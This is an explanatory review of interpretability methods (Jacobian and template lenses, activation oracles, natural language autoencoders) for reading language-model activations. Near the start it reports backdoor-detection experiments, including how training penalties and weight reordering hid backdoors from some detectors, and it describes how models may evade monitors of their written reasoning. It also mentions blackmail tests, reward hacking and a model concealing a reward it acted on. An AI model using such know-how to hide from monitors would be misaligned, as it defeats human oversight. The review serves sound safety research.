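| Activations, logit lens | 131 | 13,983 | 131 |
| Activations, Jacobian lens | 22 | 616 | 22 |
| Activations, J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 |
| Output scores | 1 | over 8,500 | 1 |

For the middle column, Petrowitsch and colleagues penalised a model for giving whale words any real probability when the trigger was absent. This removed most of the trace from its activations and outputs on ordinary text, but not from its weights. For the last column, they reordered and rescaled the model's internal units without changing its behaviour. That hid the change from the weight comparison but not from the other comparisons, so an auditor would need both kinds of method.

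The weight comparison with the J++-lens put a telling word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. In most individual layers, the standard Jacobian lens ranked telling words higher than the logit lens did, but it also raised the same irrelevant words in many layers, so its combined list was rarely better. For activation differences, both Jacobian-based lenses helped with some backdoors but not others.

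Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For one version of the harmful-compliance backdoor, the words that had pointed to the backdoor ranked just as highly in the control model. The method had detected that fine-tuning affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off. The coding model raises a similar problem, because documents about cheating were enough to put "fake" in its readout.

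The results come from one small model, with one training run per backdoor. The backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data, so a backdoor hidden in a large, legitimate dataset could be much harder to find. The researchers chose the telling words in advance. They expect a model fine-tuned to talk about whales for innocent reasons to produce much the same list.

### Readouts as monitors

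Lens readouts take little compute, so a developer could run them on very large numbers of transcripts and send the suspicious ones to a reviewer. Developers currently rely heavily on reading what models write as they reason. Nanda expects this to become less reliable as models do more in a single forward pass and have less need to write down their steps. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that pre-release tests already indicate a weakening in several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor. OpenAI, as quoted by thezvi, found GPT-6.2 Astra better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests.

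Nanda considers the lens clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less useful for confirming them. Nobody has yet measured how often alarming words appear in readouts from innocent transcripts, so a developer can't tell how much weight to give a single alarming word. For now, the lens is best suited to the start of an investigation, when someone already has a strange transcript and can use other methods to test whatever the readout suggests.

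Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient to catch misaligned behaviour. Well-practised computations can bypass it, so a model that has misbehaved often enough in training might do so without any trace in the readout. Monitoring could also miss a plan whose main idea has no single-token name. The whale backdoor suggests that evasion could be deliberate too, since a penalty on a few words removed most of their trace from the activations on ordinary prompts. A developer who penalised a model for alarming readouts might get the same result by accident, which is a reason to use the lens to check models but not to train them.

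## Which layers and which tasks leave a readable trace

Someone monitoring a model with a lens may get an empty readout because the concept is absent, because they picked a layer where the lens finds nothing, or because the model is using the information in a form the lens can't read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* investigates the last two explanations by measuring how readouts change with depth and by comparing tasks that need the same piece of information.

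### Three bands of layers

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, readouts from roughly the bottom third of the layers are mostly noise. Readable concepts appear from about L38 to L92, and in the last few layers the readout switches to the predicted next token. Gurnee and colleagues call these bands "sensory", "workspace" and "motor".

Within the middle band, general words often come before specific ones. On the question about Mars, "color" appeared in the early workspace layers, followed by "Mars" and then "red", much as "arithmetic" came before "nine" and "seven" in the copying task. The overdose warning came from L58. For the longer sum, 21 reached the top of the readout at around L71 and 42 at around L79. These depths are only a rough guide to when concepts appear, because the researchers chose which layer to display for some examples and ran the longer sum on a different model, Opus 4.5.

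A model can also use the same concept differently at different depths. Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that hint at a concept without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model either to name the country or to name one the sentence was not describing, and kept 63 items on which it could reliably do both. They then removed the lens vector for the hinted concept, here "France".

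Removing the concept of France from L75 to L92 made the model less likely to say "France", whether it was told to name the country or to avoid naming it. Removing the concept from L38 to L54 hardly affected naming, but the model failed to avoid "France" about five times as often. Suppressing a different concept of the same kind by an equal amount had a much smaller effect. So the model seems to need the concept in the earlier layers to avoid the word, while in the later layers the concept makes it more likely to say the word.

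### How to locate the boundaries

To find the boundaries, the researchers first compared the lens vectors of different layers. At each layer, they calculated how similar every pair of lens vectors is, such as "dog" and "cat" or "dog" and "seven". This gives one table of similarities per layer. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) then measures how well the tables of two layers match:

CKA(K, L) = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

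where K and L are the two tables after centring. A score near 1 means that the words stand in the same relations to one another at both layers, even if the vectors themselves have rotated. The scores fell into three blocks: one covering about the first third of the model, a long one in the middle and a small one at the end.

Four other measurements changed at about the same depths.

| Measurement | First third | Middle band | Last few layers |
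|---|---|---|---|
| How often the lens predicts the model's next token | almost never | slowly more often | much more often |
| How peaked the readout is | hardly at all | strongly | less |
| How long the top word persists from token to token | about as long as chance predicts | much longer | closer to chance |
| Share of the available dimensions the lens vectors occupy | small | large | larger still |

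The researchers measured peakedness by excess kurtosis, which is the average of ((s − mean)/standard deviation)⁴ over the scores s, minus 3. It is zero for a bell curve and high when a few scores are far above the rest, as when "orange" stands out from the whole vocabulary in a readout. Persistence distinguishes a topic, which can stay at the top of the readout for many tokens, from a prediction of the next token, which has to change each time.

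The percentages given for the boundaries are approximate. Sampling only 25 layers makes the blocks look more sharply divided, and in some models the change was more gradual. Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose the upper boundary partly after seeing the results, and that they have no principled definition that separates workspace concepts from words the model is about to write, which sometimes appear in the middle band too.

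In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda reports somewhat similar but notably less clean blocks in Qwen 3.6 27B. The middle band looked like two or three overlapping bands, making four or five bands in total. Applying the L38 and L92 boundaries to another model without checking them would therefore be unwise.

An older paper, *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), also proposed more than three stages. It used a different kind of experiment, deleting and swapping whole layers to see what models could tolerate, and arrived at four stages. The model first joins word fragments, then builds up features of the text while making little progress towards the next token. Next it turns those features into predictions, and finally it removes features that add noise to the prediction. The second stage resembles the workspace band because the model works on the meaning of the text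 before committing to a word.

### A blend of two countries

All the measurements in the table use the Jacobian lens, so they might reflect the lens more than the model. To check, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model an input that mixed two countries and measured when the model settled on one.

In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a mixture of two countries' input vectors:

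e = (1 − α) e_B + α e_A

With α = 0 the model receives country B, with α = 1 it receives country A, and values in between give a blend that no real text contains. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. At each layer, they measured how far the activation had moved from its value for pure B towards its value for pure A. If h(α) is the activation for a given blend, this share is

s = ⟨h(α) − h(0), h(1) − h(0)⟩ / ‖h(1) − h(0)‖²

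At the input, the share s equals α, so a blend that is 30% country A has a share of 0.3. The early layers roughly preserved this proportion. From around L38, the share was close to 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them as α passed a threshold. This measurement doesn't use the lens, but it indicates about the same depth as the lens-based measurements.

The switch sharpens gradually across layers, however. The researchers measured its width, which is how much α had to change for the share to go from 10% to 90%. The width would be 0.8 if the share equaled α. It fell steeply between about L21 and L42, so L38 is near the end of the change. The part of the activation along the two countries' lens vectors sharpened slightly earlier than the rest.

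The model also seems to favor one country when the evidence is balanced. For each pair of countries, the researchers found the blend that was most ambiguous on average and looked at individual sentences. In the early layers, most shares were near 0.5. About halfway up the model, the share in the J-space part was near 0 or 1 in most sentences, while the share in the rest of the activation was often still in between. By the middle of the workspace band, both were mostly near 0 or 1.

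Gurnee and colleagues note that Janiak and colleagues had already found sharp boundaries of this kind in middle layers. This makes it more likely that L38 marks a real change in the model. But the test only establishes when a model commits to one of two country names, so readable concepts could already be present before then.

### Whether the early layers are really silent

Gurnee and colleagues don't settle what causes the noise in the first third of the model. The early layers may be doing low-level work that has no natural description in words, or they may hold concepts in a form that the Jacobian lens can't read.

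Some low-level work certainly happens in the early layers. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) traces the joining of an English word's fragments to layer 1 of Llama2-7B. Attention sends a signal from the earlier fragments to the last one, through the fragments in between if necessary, and the MLP block combines it with the last fragment's vector. But if a model can assemble words this early, assembly alone can't explain why a whole third of Sonnet 4.5 is hard to read.

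In early layers, the Jacobian lens's vectors occupy only a small share of the available dimensions, as the last row of the table shows. This limits how many concepts the lens can distinguish, whatever the activation contains. These vectors are also nearly at right angles to the logit lens's vectors. The cosine similarity between the two sets rises from near zero to around 0.7 between about L38 and L58, and in this range the Jacobian lens most often finds concepts that the logit lens misses. The logit lens gives useful readouts only from about L62. A better lens might make layers readable even earlier than the Jacobian lens does.

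The R-lens results suggest that this is possible, as do Zahedi and colleagues' readouts from Gemma-3-4B-it. In those readouts, the state containing a city was typically readable at the city's token from layer 7 of 34, about 20% of the way up. Even in the blended-country test, the name of an unblended country appeared in the readout after only a few layers, although that may be little more than a repetition of the input.

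The answer is probably a mixture. The blended-country test is some evidence that the model itself changes over these layers, but the results from the R-lens and Gemma make it risky to treat an empty readout from an early layer as proof that nothing readable is there.

### How much the readable part can hold

Gurnee and colleagues estimated how many lens vectors are active at once. They rebuilt each activation by adding one lens vector at a time and recording how much each improved the match. Any large collection of vectors will fit somewhat by chance, so they repeated the process with random directions and stopped counting when lens vectors no longer improved the match more than random directions did. The typical count was near zero in the first third of the model and about 25 in the workspace band, though it varied with the text.

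These vectors explained at most 10% of the activations' variance beyond what the random directions did. To examine the rest, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into a large dictionary of learned features. They treated a feature as readable if the lens gave it a sharply peaked list of words. After they excluded features that mainly predict the next token, at most about 15% of the dictionary qualified. Features with the least peaked lists mostly tracked details of syntax and formatting, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation or the variable in a loop that counts down.

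Twenty-five active vectors may represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, because "whale", "fish" and "ocean" may all be part of a single thought about sea animals. The researchers tested this by giving the model lists of 80 words and reading the activation at every comma. They counted a word as present if it reached the top 25 at any workspace layer.

When the words were unrelated, only about six of those the model had already read were present at a time, and this number did not grow as the list went on. At a single layer, L79, it was one or two. When the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 were present after the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet read, so it was evidently representing the category rather than memorising the list. When a list switched from animals to colours, most of the animals disappeared after a single colour.

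These figures describe only the concepts active at one point in the text. When few concepts are active at a comma, the others may still be available to the model, because attention can fetch information from earlier tokens.

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, suggest that 25 overstates the true capacity because the vectors include redundant words and several aspects of the same thing. They compare it with the three or four items usually estimated for human working memory. In another commentary that Anthropic invited, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study AI consciousness, point out that the count could also be too low, because a lens limited to single tokens will miss some concepts. The list experiment largely deals with redundancy, but it can't count concepts that the lens has no word for.

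### "Spanish" in the readout but not in use

In an earlier example, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed what the model said about a Spanish passage but not how it continued the text. Gurnee and colleagues repeated this test on passages in other languages and added a task in which the model had to say whether the passage switched languages partway through. The language's name appeared in the readout about equally often in all the tasks.

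They made the swap only at the tokens of the question.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes | Yes | Yes |

In the last task, the researchers inserted a French sentence into the Spanish passage. The model still noticed it after the swap, even though the swapped-in concept matched the inserted sentence. Across eight passages, the swap changed the answer to questions about the language nearly every time but had little effect on the other two tasks.

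*J-Space* interprets this as at least two routes for using the same fact, one for automatic language processing and one for reports and flexible reasoning, with the swap disrupting only the second. The experiment shows that the question-answering tasks depend on a concept that the other two tasks don't need. It gives less evidence about where the information for those two comes from. The swap left the passage unchanged, so the model could still identify the language directly from the Spanish words, or from a copy of "Spanish" at one of their tokens.

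### Counting characters

When the model wraps lines at a fixed width, it uses a character count that the readout doesn't show. Across 11 passages, it broke lines at about the right place, but the readouts contained essentially no numbers.

In one example, when the researchers asked how long the line was, the model answered "46" and numbers appeared in the readout at 20 token positions. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the model answered "F", for "forty-six", and numbers appeared at more positions, although the answer contained none. The model probably needs a readable number most when it has to use that number in a further step.

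The researchers also swapped every count in the forties for the matching count in the sixties, at every token. The answer "46" became "65", which is close to the expected 66, and "F" became "S", the first letter of any number in the sixties. The model still broke its lines in the same place.

The model wraps its lines correctly while the readout contains no number, and asking it a simple question brings the number into the readout. These results are better evidence than the swap's failure on line breaks, because the swap had no readable number to exchange and so could hardly have had any effect.

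Asking about grammar can make it show up in the readout in the same way. Given a passage whose next word should be an adjective, the model correctly continued with "unacceptable", but "adjective" didn't appear in the readout. When the researchers asked what part of speech the next word would be, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the passage. They saw similar changes for past tense, British spelling and several other properties. The passage was identical each time, so the question must have caused the difference.

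Counting is also less reliable than the clearest examples suggest. In another test, the researchers told the model to count the characters in each line silently while reading. After a line of 40 characters, the readout moved from "lines" and "length" to "forty", but 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty" appeared too. In Opus 4.5, the share of top-ranked numbers that matched the true width ranged from 14% to 56%, depending on the wording of the instruction. The model may hold only an approximate count, or the lens may blur neighbouring numbers.

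### Removing the ten strongest concepts

Each of these experiments targets one concept. To find out which abilities depend on readable concepts in general, Gurnee and colleagues applied the ablation that had left Sonnet 4.5 unable to answer two-hop questions to 14 tasks in all. This ablation removes the ten strongest lens vectors at every token but spares those for the model's ten most likely next tokens. The researchers made it lighter or heavier by changing the number of layers it covered.

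Apart from two versions of a mathematics test, the tasks fell into two groups.

| Little or no loss, even under heavy ablation | Scores well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Trivia questions |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Summarising |
| Judging sentiment | Translating |
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable English | Completing analogies |
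| Picking the odd one out | Decoding a simple cipher |
| | Two-hop questions |
| | Writing sonnets |

Removing the readable concepts also hurt ordinary text prediction much less than it hurt answers to the two-hop questions. The predictions that did change often depended on something the model had inferred from the whole passage, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a plant's name. In those cases, the model wrote something plausible but generic instead.

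Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model can parse and classify text without the J-space, but struggles to infer something about the context and then write something that depends on it. The table also fits a simpler description. The model mostly chooses between options or copies from a passage in the left column, but has to produce its own answer in the right column. An impaired model could easily do better at the tasks in the left column. For example, exam and trivia questions both test stored knowledge, but only the trivia scores collapsed.

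This makes it hard to predict which tasks depend on readable concepts in the J-space, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet do so. Anthropic's summary of the study lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space, which is hard to reconcile with the trivia result unless "simple" excludes many trivia questions. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that "automatic" could be defined as whatever a model can do without the J-space. That definition would be workable, but it would make the claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space true by definition.

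The other two tasks were the school mathematics problems, on which written working protected the model from the ablation because it could read its earlier results from the text. The design of the ablation may also contribute to this protection. When the model is about to write "42", that number is probably among its ten most likely next tokens, so the ablation leaves its vector intact. When the model has to answer directly, the same number is an unwritten intermediate result, and the ablation can remove its vector. The comparison is still good evidence that writing reduces the need for readable concepts, but it may overstate the reduction.

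### The global workspace interpretation

Gurnee and colleagues explain the difference between these tasks with global workspace theory, which the neuroscience literature traces back to Bernard Baars. According to the theory, the brain consists of many specialised processors that mostly work separately and unconsciously. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, which makes it available to all the processors. A person can then report it, reason with it and use it for whatever they are doing.

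Philosophers call this kind of availability "access consciousness" and distinguish it from phenomenal consciousness, the subjective experience of being in a state. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space does much of what a workspace does, but they take no position on whether a language model experiences anything.

Much of the evidence for the analogy comes from experiments already described. The model can report concepts in the J-space, bring them up on instruction, use them as middle steps and apply the same one to different questions, while many routine tasks proceed without them. The researchers also looked for signs of broadcasting in the model's weights. They measured how strongly the next layer's MLP block responds to a direction v, compared with random directions u:

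gain(v) = ‖MLP(v)‖ / median ‖MLP(u)‖

The gain for lens vectors was about 1 before the workspace band and rose to roughly 10 within it. The gain for the directions that individual MLP neurons write to stayed near 1 throughout.

The attention heads that the model needed to report planted thoughts provide further evidence of broadcasting. When the researchers switched them off, only 67% of the top 25 words in the readout remained at the most affected layers, compared with 86% when they switched off the same number of random heads. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads, so these heads affect the readout much more than they affect ordinary text prediction.

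Butlin and colleagues accept that the study has found a privileged set of concepts, which the model can report and use in reasoning. They are not yet convinced that these concepts form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what happens to it afterwards. The lens selects directions with a large effect on later output, so their unusually strong effects inside the model are partly to be expected. The attention results are also averages, so individual heads could each carry only a fragment of the J-space.

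A full global workspace would need still more, including specialised modules that all receive the same information. Gurnee and colleagues say they have not found clearly separate modules. They also describe several other differences from the brain:

- **Feedback.** The brain sustains a thought through loops between its regions. A transformer passes information upwards through a fixed number of layers, and can extend its thinking only by writing tokens and reading them back.
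- **Memory.** Attention gives the model access to representations at any earlier token, while human working memory fades within seconds.
- **Words.** The J-space consists of directions tied to words and word fragments, while people can also be conscious of images and movements.
- **Self.** The workspace already exists in the base model, before training gives it the Assistant's point of view. In people, conscious access and a sense of self are much harder to separate.

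The lack of feedback may matter less than it seems. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a stack of layers can carry out the same steps as a loop, but only as many steps as it has layers. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that depth could stand in for time, since the model works through a sum in stages.

Workspace theory predicts a sudden, all-or-nothing change, called ignition, when information becomes conscious. Dehaene and Naccache say that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated" in the model. The blended-country test, which the researchers added after the first draft of their commentary, provides some evidence for it. But the test uses two clear, competing concepts, whereas many experiments on people vary the strength of a single stimulus until it is barely noticeable. In people, the same stimulus at the threshold can also have different outcomes on different trials. The split results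 in Claude came from different sentences, each of which could have its own threshold.

Dehaene and Naccache also proposed tests that neuroscientists use on people and animals. One measures whether a subject can connect two events separated by a delay, which they believe requires conscious access. Jack Lindsey, one of the study's lead researchers, suggested a version for language models that uses word sequences whose last word depends on the first. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", with a varying number of unrelated words in between. Dehaene and Naccache report preliminary results in which removing the J-space impaired completion over longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent. This fits the analogy with conscious access, but the impairment may also occur because longer gaps make the task harder.

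Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest lens vectors, from L38 to L54, while the model described its own stream of consciousness. It still wrote fluently, but in a more mechanical style with much less language about experience. Other disturbances of the same size had little effect. Removing the vectors had the same effect when the model described someone else's experience, such as waiting by the phone for dreaded news. The J-space therefore seems to support writing about experience in general, and the result is poor evidence about whether the model has experiences of its own.

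A more basic objection is that the analogy follows from the method. *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, a critical essay, argues that a workspace theory reduced to its minimum is only a theory of reportability, and that such a theory is scientifically trivial. The essay notes that the Jacobian lens looks for representations the model can report. This is a fair criticism of treating verbal report as a discovery, but a less convincing objection to the two-hop swaps or the Spanish passages, because the lens's construction doesn't guarantee that the model will use a reportable concept in its reasoning, or that it will continue a text without using that concept.

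Nanda thinks there is compelling evidence that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, and that the J-space approximates it. He is less sure about the finer claims concerning its structure, some of which may have other explanations or fail to hold in other models. He doesn't feel qualified to judge whether it resembles the global workspace described in neuroscience. The hypothesis did seem to him to make useful predictions, but he warns that it is easy to read too much into results explained after the fact.

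## Readouts in phrases and sentences

Claude's vocabulary has no single token for "blackmail", so in the blackmail test the Jacobian lens could show only "black", and a reader had to infer the rest from the emails. "Photosynthesis" appears as "phot", which could begin several other words. A prompt injection appears as the separate entries "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to notice that they belong together.

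A list of tokens also leaves out how the concepts relate. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight". The model may be representing that spiders have eight legs, or that a spider ran over someone's legs at eight o'clock. In the audits of Claude, "fake" seemed to refer to an artificial scenario in one transcript and to an invented bug in another, and the difference was apparent only from the surrounding text.

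A more accurate lens of the same kind doesn't solve either problem. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that the J++-lens finds intermediates more reliably than the Jacobian lens or the R-lens. It averages separately over groups of activations, uses the R-lens's altered backward pass, and filters out spurious tokens. But it is still one linear map per layer to the same vocabulary, so "blackmail" would still come out as "black".

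### Directions for whole words

The template lens, which Gurnee and colleagues developed alongside the Jacobian lens, gives each word a direction however many tokens it spans. It covers about 12,700 words and works as follows:

1. For each word, collect activations at the token just before the word and average them.
2. Centre the averages by subtracting the mean over all the words. This removes whatever the positions have in common.
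3. Whiten the result, which means rescaling the space so that activations vary equally in every direction and no two directions are correlated.

To see why the third step matters, suppose activations have only two entries, the first typically varying by 100 and the second by 1, and a word's centred average is (10, 3). The first entry is larger, but it is only a tenth of its typical variation, while the second is three times its own. Whitening turns the average into (0.1, 3). Real activations need this correction because a few of their values are far larger than the rest.

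Directions for whole words make more experiments possible, such as the swap of Tchaikovsky for Beethoven.

However, the template lens lacks one advantage of the Jacobian lens, because it records the activity usually present before a word rather than the effect of that activity. Text that leads up to "photosynthesis" is often about plants, so the word's direction could partly represent "botany". The vocabulary is also still a fixed list, so a concept like prompt injection is missing unless someone included it.

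### Phrases that add up to an activation

For the oracle lens, Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to propose phrases for an activation rather than choose them from a fixed list. Each phrase corresponds to a direction, and a set of phrases is good if its directions together reconstruct the activation. The phrases explained 31% of the variance after whitening.

The 31% is a share of whitened variance, so it isn't comparable with the J-space's share of at most 10%, which the researchers measured without whitening. If activations have a variance of 99 along one direction and 1 along another, a method that captures the first perfectly and misses the second explains 99% of the ordinary variance but only 50% of the whitened variance, because whitening makes the two directions count equally. The phrases leave more than two-thirds of the whitened variance unexplained.

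Rebuilding the activation as a sum of the phrases' directions limits how much unsupported content the model can produce, because an unrelated phrase adds an unrelated direction and makes the match worse. A phrase that is wrong but close in meaning could still score well, since related phrases probably have overlapping directions.

### Asking a model what an activation contains

A different approach uses a language model to describe an activation in free-form text. Patchscopes, a 2024 method by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, does this without any training. It takes an activation from one run of a model and inserts it into a second prompt, written so that the model's continuation describes what the activation represents.

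A model has little practice at this, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that training it for the task works substantially better. Karvonen and colleagues named such trained models activation oracles. The training data pairs activations with questions whose answers researchers already know. In one example from a dataset by Pan and colleagues, a user has asked for logical paradoxes involving quantum mechanics. The oracle receives an activation from the conversation, is asked how the assistant engages the user, and has to answer that the assistant presents paradoxes about quantum mechanics.

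Oracles let a researcher ask directly about a property of interest, such as whether the model represents its situation as a test. But researchers can train them only on cases with a known right answer, which excludes the cases that matter most to safety testers.

The question can also suggest an answer. An oracle asked whether a model represents its user as a Russian speaker could say yes because the question makes it plausible. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles on Claude Opus 4.6, simply rewording a question raised or lowered scores by about 10%. One oracle confidently explained a reply about electronic locks with an unrelated theory about memorable brand names. The team used a minimal training recipe and a single narrow dataset, so better oracles may make fewer such mistakes.

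Extra practice at turning activations into text helps. In one simple exercise, the model reproduces up to 50 tokens that came before the activation. Oracles generally did better with this preparation, but after two or three million examples, some repeated the preceding text instead of answering the question.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

Natural language autoencoders need no known answers, because each description can be checked against the activation it describes. If the description captures what the activation contains, a second model should be able to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger proposed a similar design in 2023, and Chalnev arrived at a closely related method independently of Anthropic's team.

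The method uses the model under study and two copies of it. The describer is a full copy, and the reconstructor is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. Training has two stages.

In the warm start, the researchers cut off ordinary texts at random points and record the activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each shortened text and lists the features a language model would use at that point to predict what comes next. The describer learns to produce this list from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list.

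**Reinforcement learning.** The describer now writes its own descriptions. The researchers insert the activation, h, into its prompt in place of a token's usual vector, and it writes a description z. The reconstructor turns z into a new activation, R(z). Both models train to reduce the average error

L = E[ ‖h − R(z)‖² ].

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The describer receives a higher reward when the reconstruction error is smaller, and a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

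Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ],

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The warm start typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can score high without being mostly true. The reconstructor is a language model, so a rough account of the topic may be enough for it to produce a typical activation for such a text. The researchers also tested whether descriptions contained information they knew the model had, such as a user's occupation. Results improved during training, but sometimes only a little. On one classification test, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

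### A reply in Russian

The most useful descriptions suggest possibilities that nobody had thought to ask about. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in a foreign language to a message written entirely in English. In one case, the model answered in Russian. The message mentioned vodka, but that does not seem to explain the reply, because the descriptions referred to Russian at tokens before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

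Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five of these transcripts, each involving a different language. The descriptions named the language of the eventual reply well before the model wrote anything in it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian case, the model's processing seemed to center on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian.

This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated foreign prompts in the training data into English but left the replies untranslated, which would have taught the model to guess a user's "real" language from slight cues. They searched the data and found such examples. This corroborates the descriptions unusually well, because they led to a prediction about something outside the model that the researchers could check without any readout.

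### Changing the description to change the model

Researchers can also use the reconstructor to test whether a description refers to anything the model uses. They edit the description, reconstruct an activation from each version, and add the difference to the model's real activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on the poem about the carrot, in which Opus 4.6 planned to end the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description. With a strong enough edit, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house", as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were barely coherent.

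Adding the idea of a mouse might make the model say "mouse" whatever it had planned, a problem that a second experiment avoids. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the description at a single token of the prompt to mention a penalty instead of a reward. After this edit, the model gave odd numbers much more often than after a random change of the same kind.

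That edit does not specify an odd number, so the model must have used the altered information to choose its answer. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

### Why the descriptions contain false details

Descriptions regularly include false claims about the text. One for the carrot poem quoted an introductory line that didn't exist. A description for a passage about a historical dynasty might name a king the passage never mentions.

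Training the describer and the reconstructor together can let such errors persist. Suppose the describer names one particular king whenever a text concerns his dynasty. A reconstructor trained on descriptions from another source would produce an activation for a text about that king, and the larger error would lower the describer's reward. But a reconstructor trained on this describer's own output learns that the name only signals the dynasty. It then rebuilds the activation well, so naming the king doesn't lower the describer's reward.

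In the extreme case, the two models could end up using a private code. Something like this happened in early experiments without a warm start, where some descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving.

The finished autoencoders show little sign of a code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the variance explained only slightly. These changes would have destroyed a code hidden in the wording or the order, but not one that relied on mentioning the king, because the French translation still names him.

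The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning. Joint training therefore better explains why false details persist than where they come from. The warm start is a plausible source. In it, the describer learns to imitate lists written by a model given the whole text, although it receives only a single activation. It may learn to sound equally specific and fill in details that the activation doesn't contain.

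Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found three patterns that help a reader judge a claim:

- Claims about the general theme of a text were more often true than claims about names or quotations.
- Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were more often true than those that appeared once.
- Deleting a true claim from a description made the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one, but this varied too much to settle individual cases.

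These patterns come from claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. There is no comparable way to check claims that the model "suspects a test", and they may be wrong at a different rate.

The describer could also go beyond the activation by reasoning about it. In the question about the animal that spins webs, an activation might contain "webs" and "legs" but not yet "spider". A capable describer could infer "spider" and include it in the description. This resembles the tuned lens's tendency to skip to the answer, and it makes a description weaker evidence than a lens readout for whether the model has already computed an intermediate.

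### What each kind of readout costs

Anthropic's researchers often compare these methods with sparse autoencoders. Each feature in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is a fixed direction, which leaves less room for invented content, but someone has to work out what each feature means, usually from the texts that activate it most. The number of activations is also a problem. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern syntax or other details irrelevant to safety.

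One remedy is to average the activations over a whole turn of the conversation before splitting them into features. In a test on a small Qwen model, the assistant wrongly said that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest ordinary features were about arithmetic and digits, while the strongest turn-averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model chose the turn-averaged features as the fuller description 77% of the time. But they were less precise, identifying the right turn among ten in 74% of cases, compared with 95% for ordinary features.

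| Method | What it produces | Cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | Ranked tokens | One matrix multiplication per layer | Word fragments, no relations between concepts |
| Template lens | Ranked words from a fixed list | Low once the averages exist | Words that merely share a context |
| Oracle lens | Phrases | A trained model has to propose phrases | Similar phrases with overlapping directions |
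| Sparse autoencoder | Features from a learned dictionary | Expensive to train, cheaper to apply | Missing features, wrong labels |
| Activation oracle | Answers to questions | Training, then generated text for each question | Guesses that the question suggests |
| Natural language autoencoder | Short paragraphs | Two trained models, about 500 tokens per activation | False details, conclusions the model never reached |

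Training the autoencoder takes far more compute than building a Jacobian lens. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or about 576 chip-hours. Nanda's team built its rough Jacobian lens for a 397-billion-parameter model in about eight chip-hours. Applying the autoencoder also takes a lot of compute, because describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard a transcript of that length as roughly the practical limit.

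Each natural language autoencoder also reads only the layer it was trained on. The lens could follow 21, 42 and 49 across layers as the model worked out a sum, because it has a map for every layer. An autoencoder two-thirds of the way up would read the calculation only at that layer. What a tester finds can therefore depend on the layer chosen. In the model trained to please reward models, descriptions from an autoencoder just below the midpoint often mentioned reward-model bias. Descriptions from one two-thirds of the way up mentioned individual biases, such as the preference for chocolate, but never reward models.

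### Eighteen claims about six transcripts

To compare the methods on realistic work, researchers had an automated investigator try to recover 18 claims about six transcripts using readouts from the Jacobian lens, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The Jacobian lens matched the more compute-intensive methods except on transcripts that involved language switching and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

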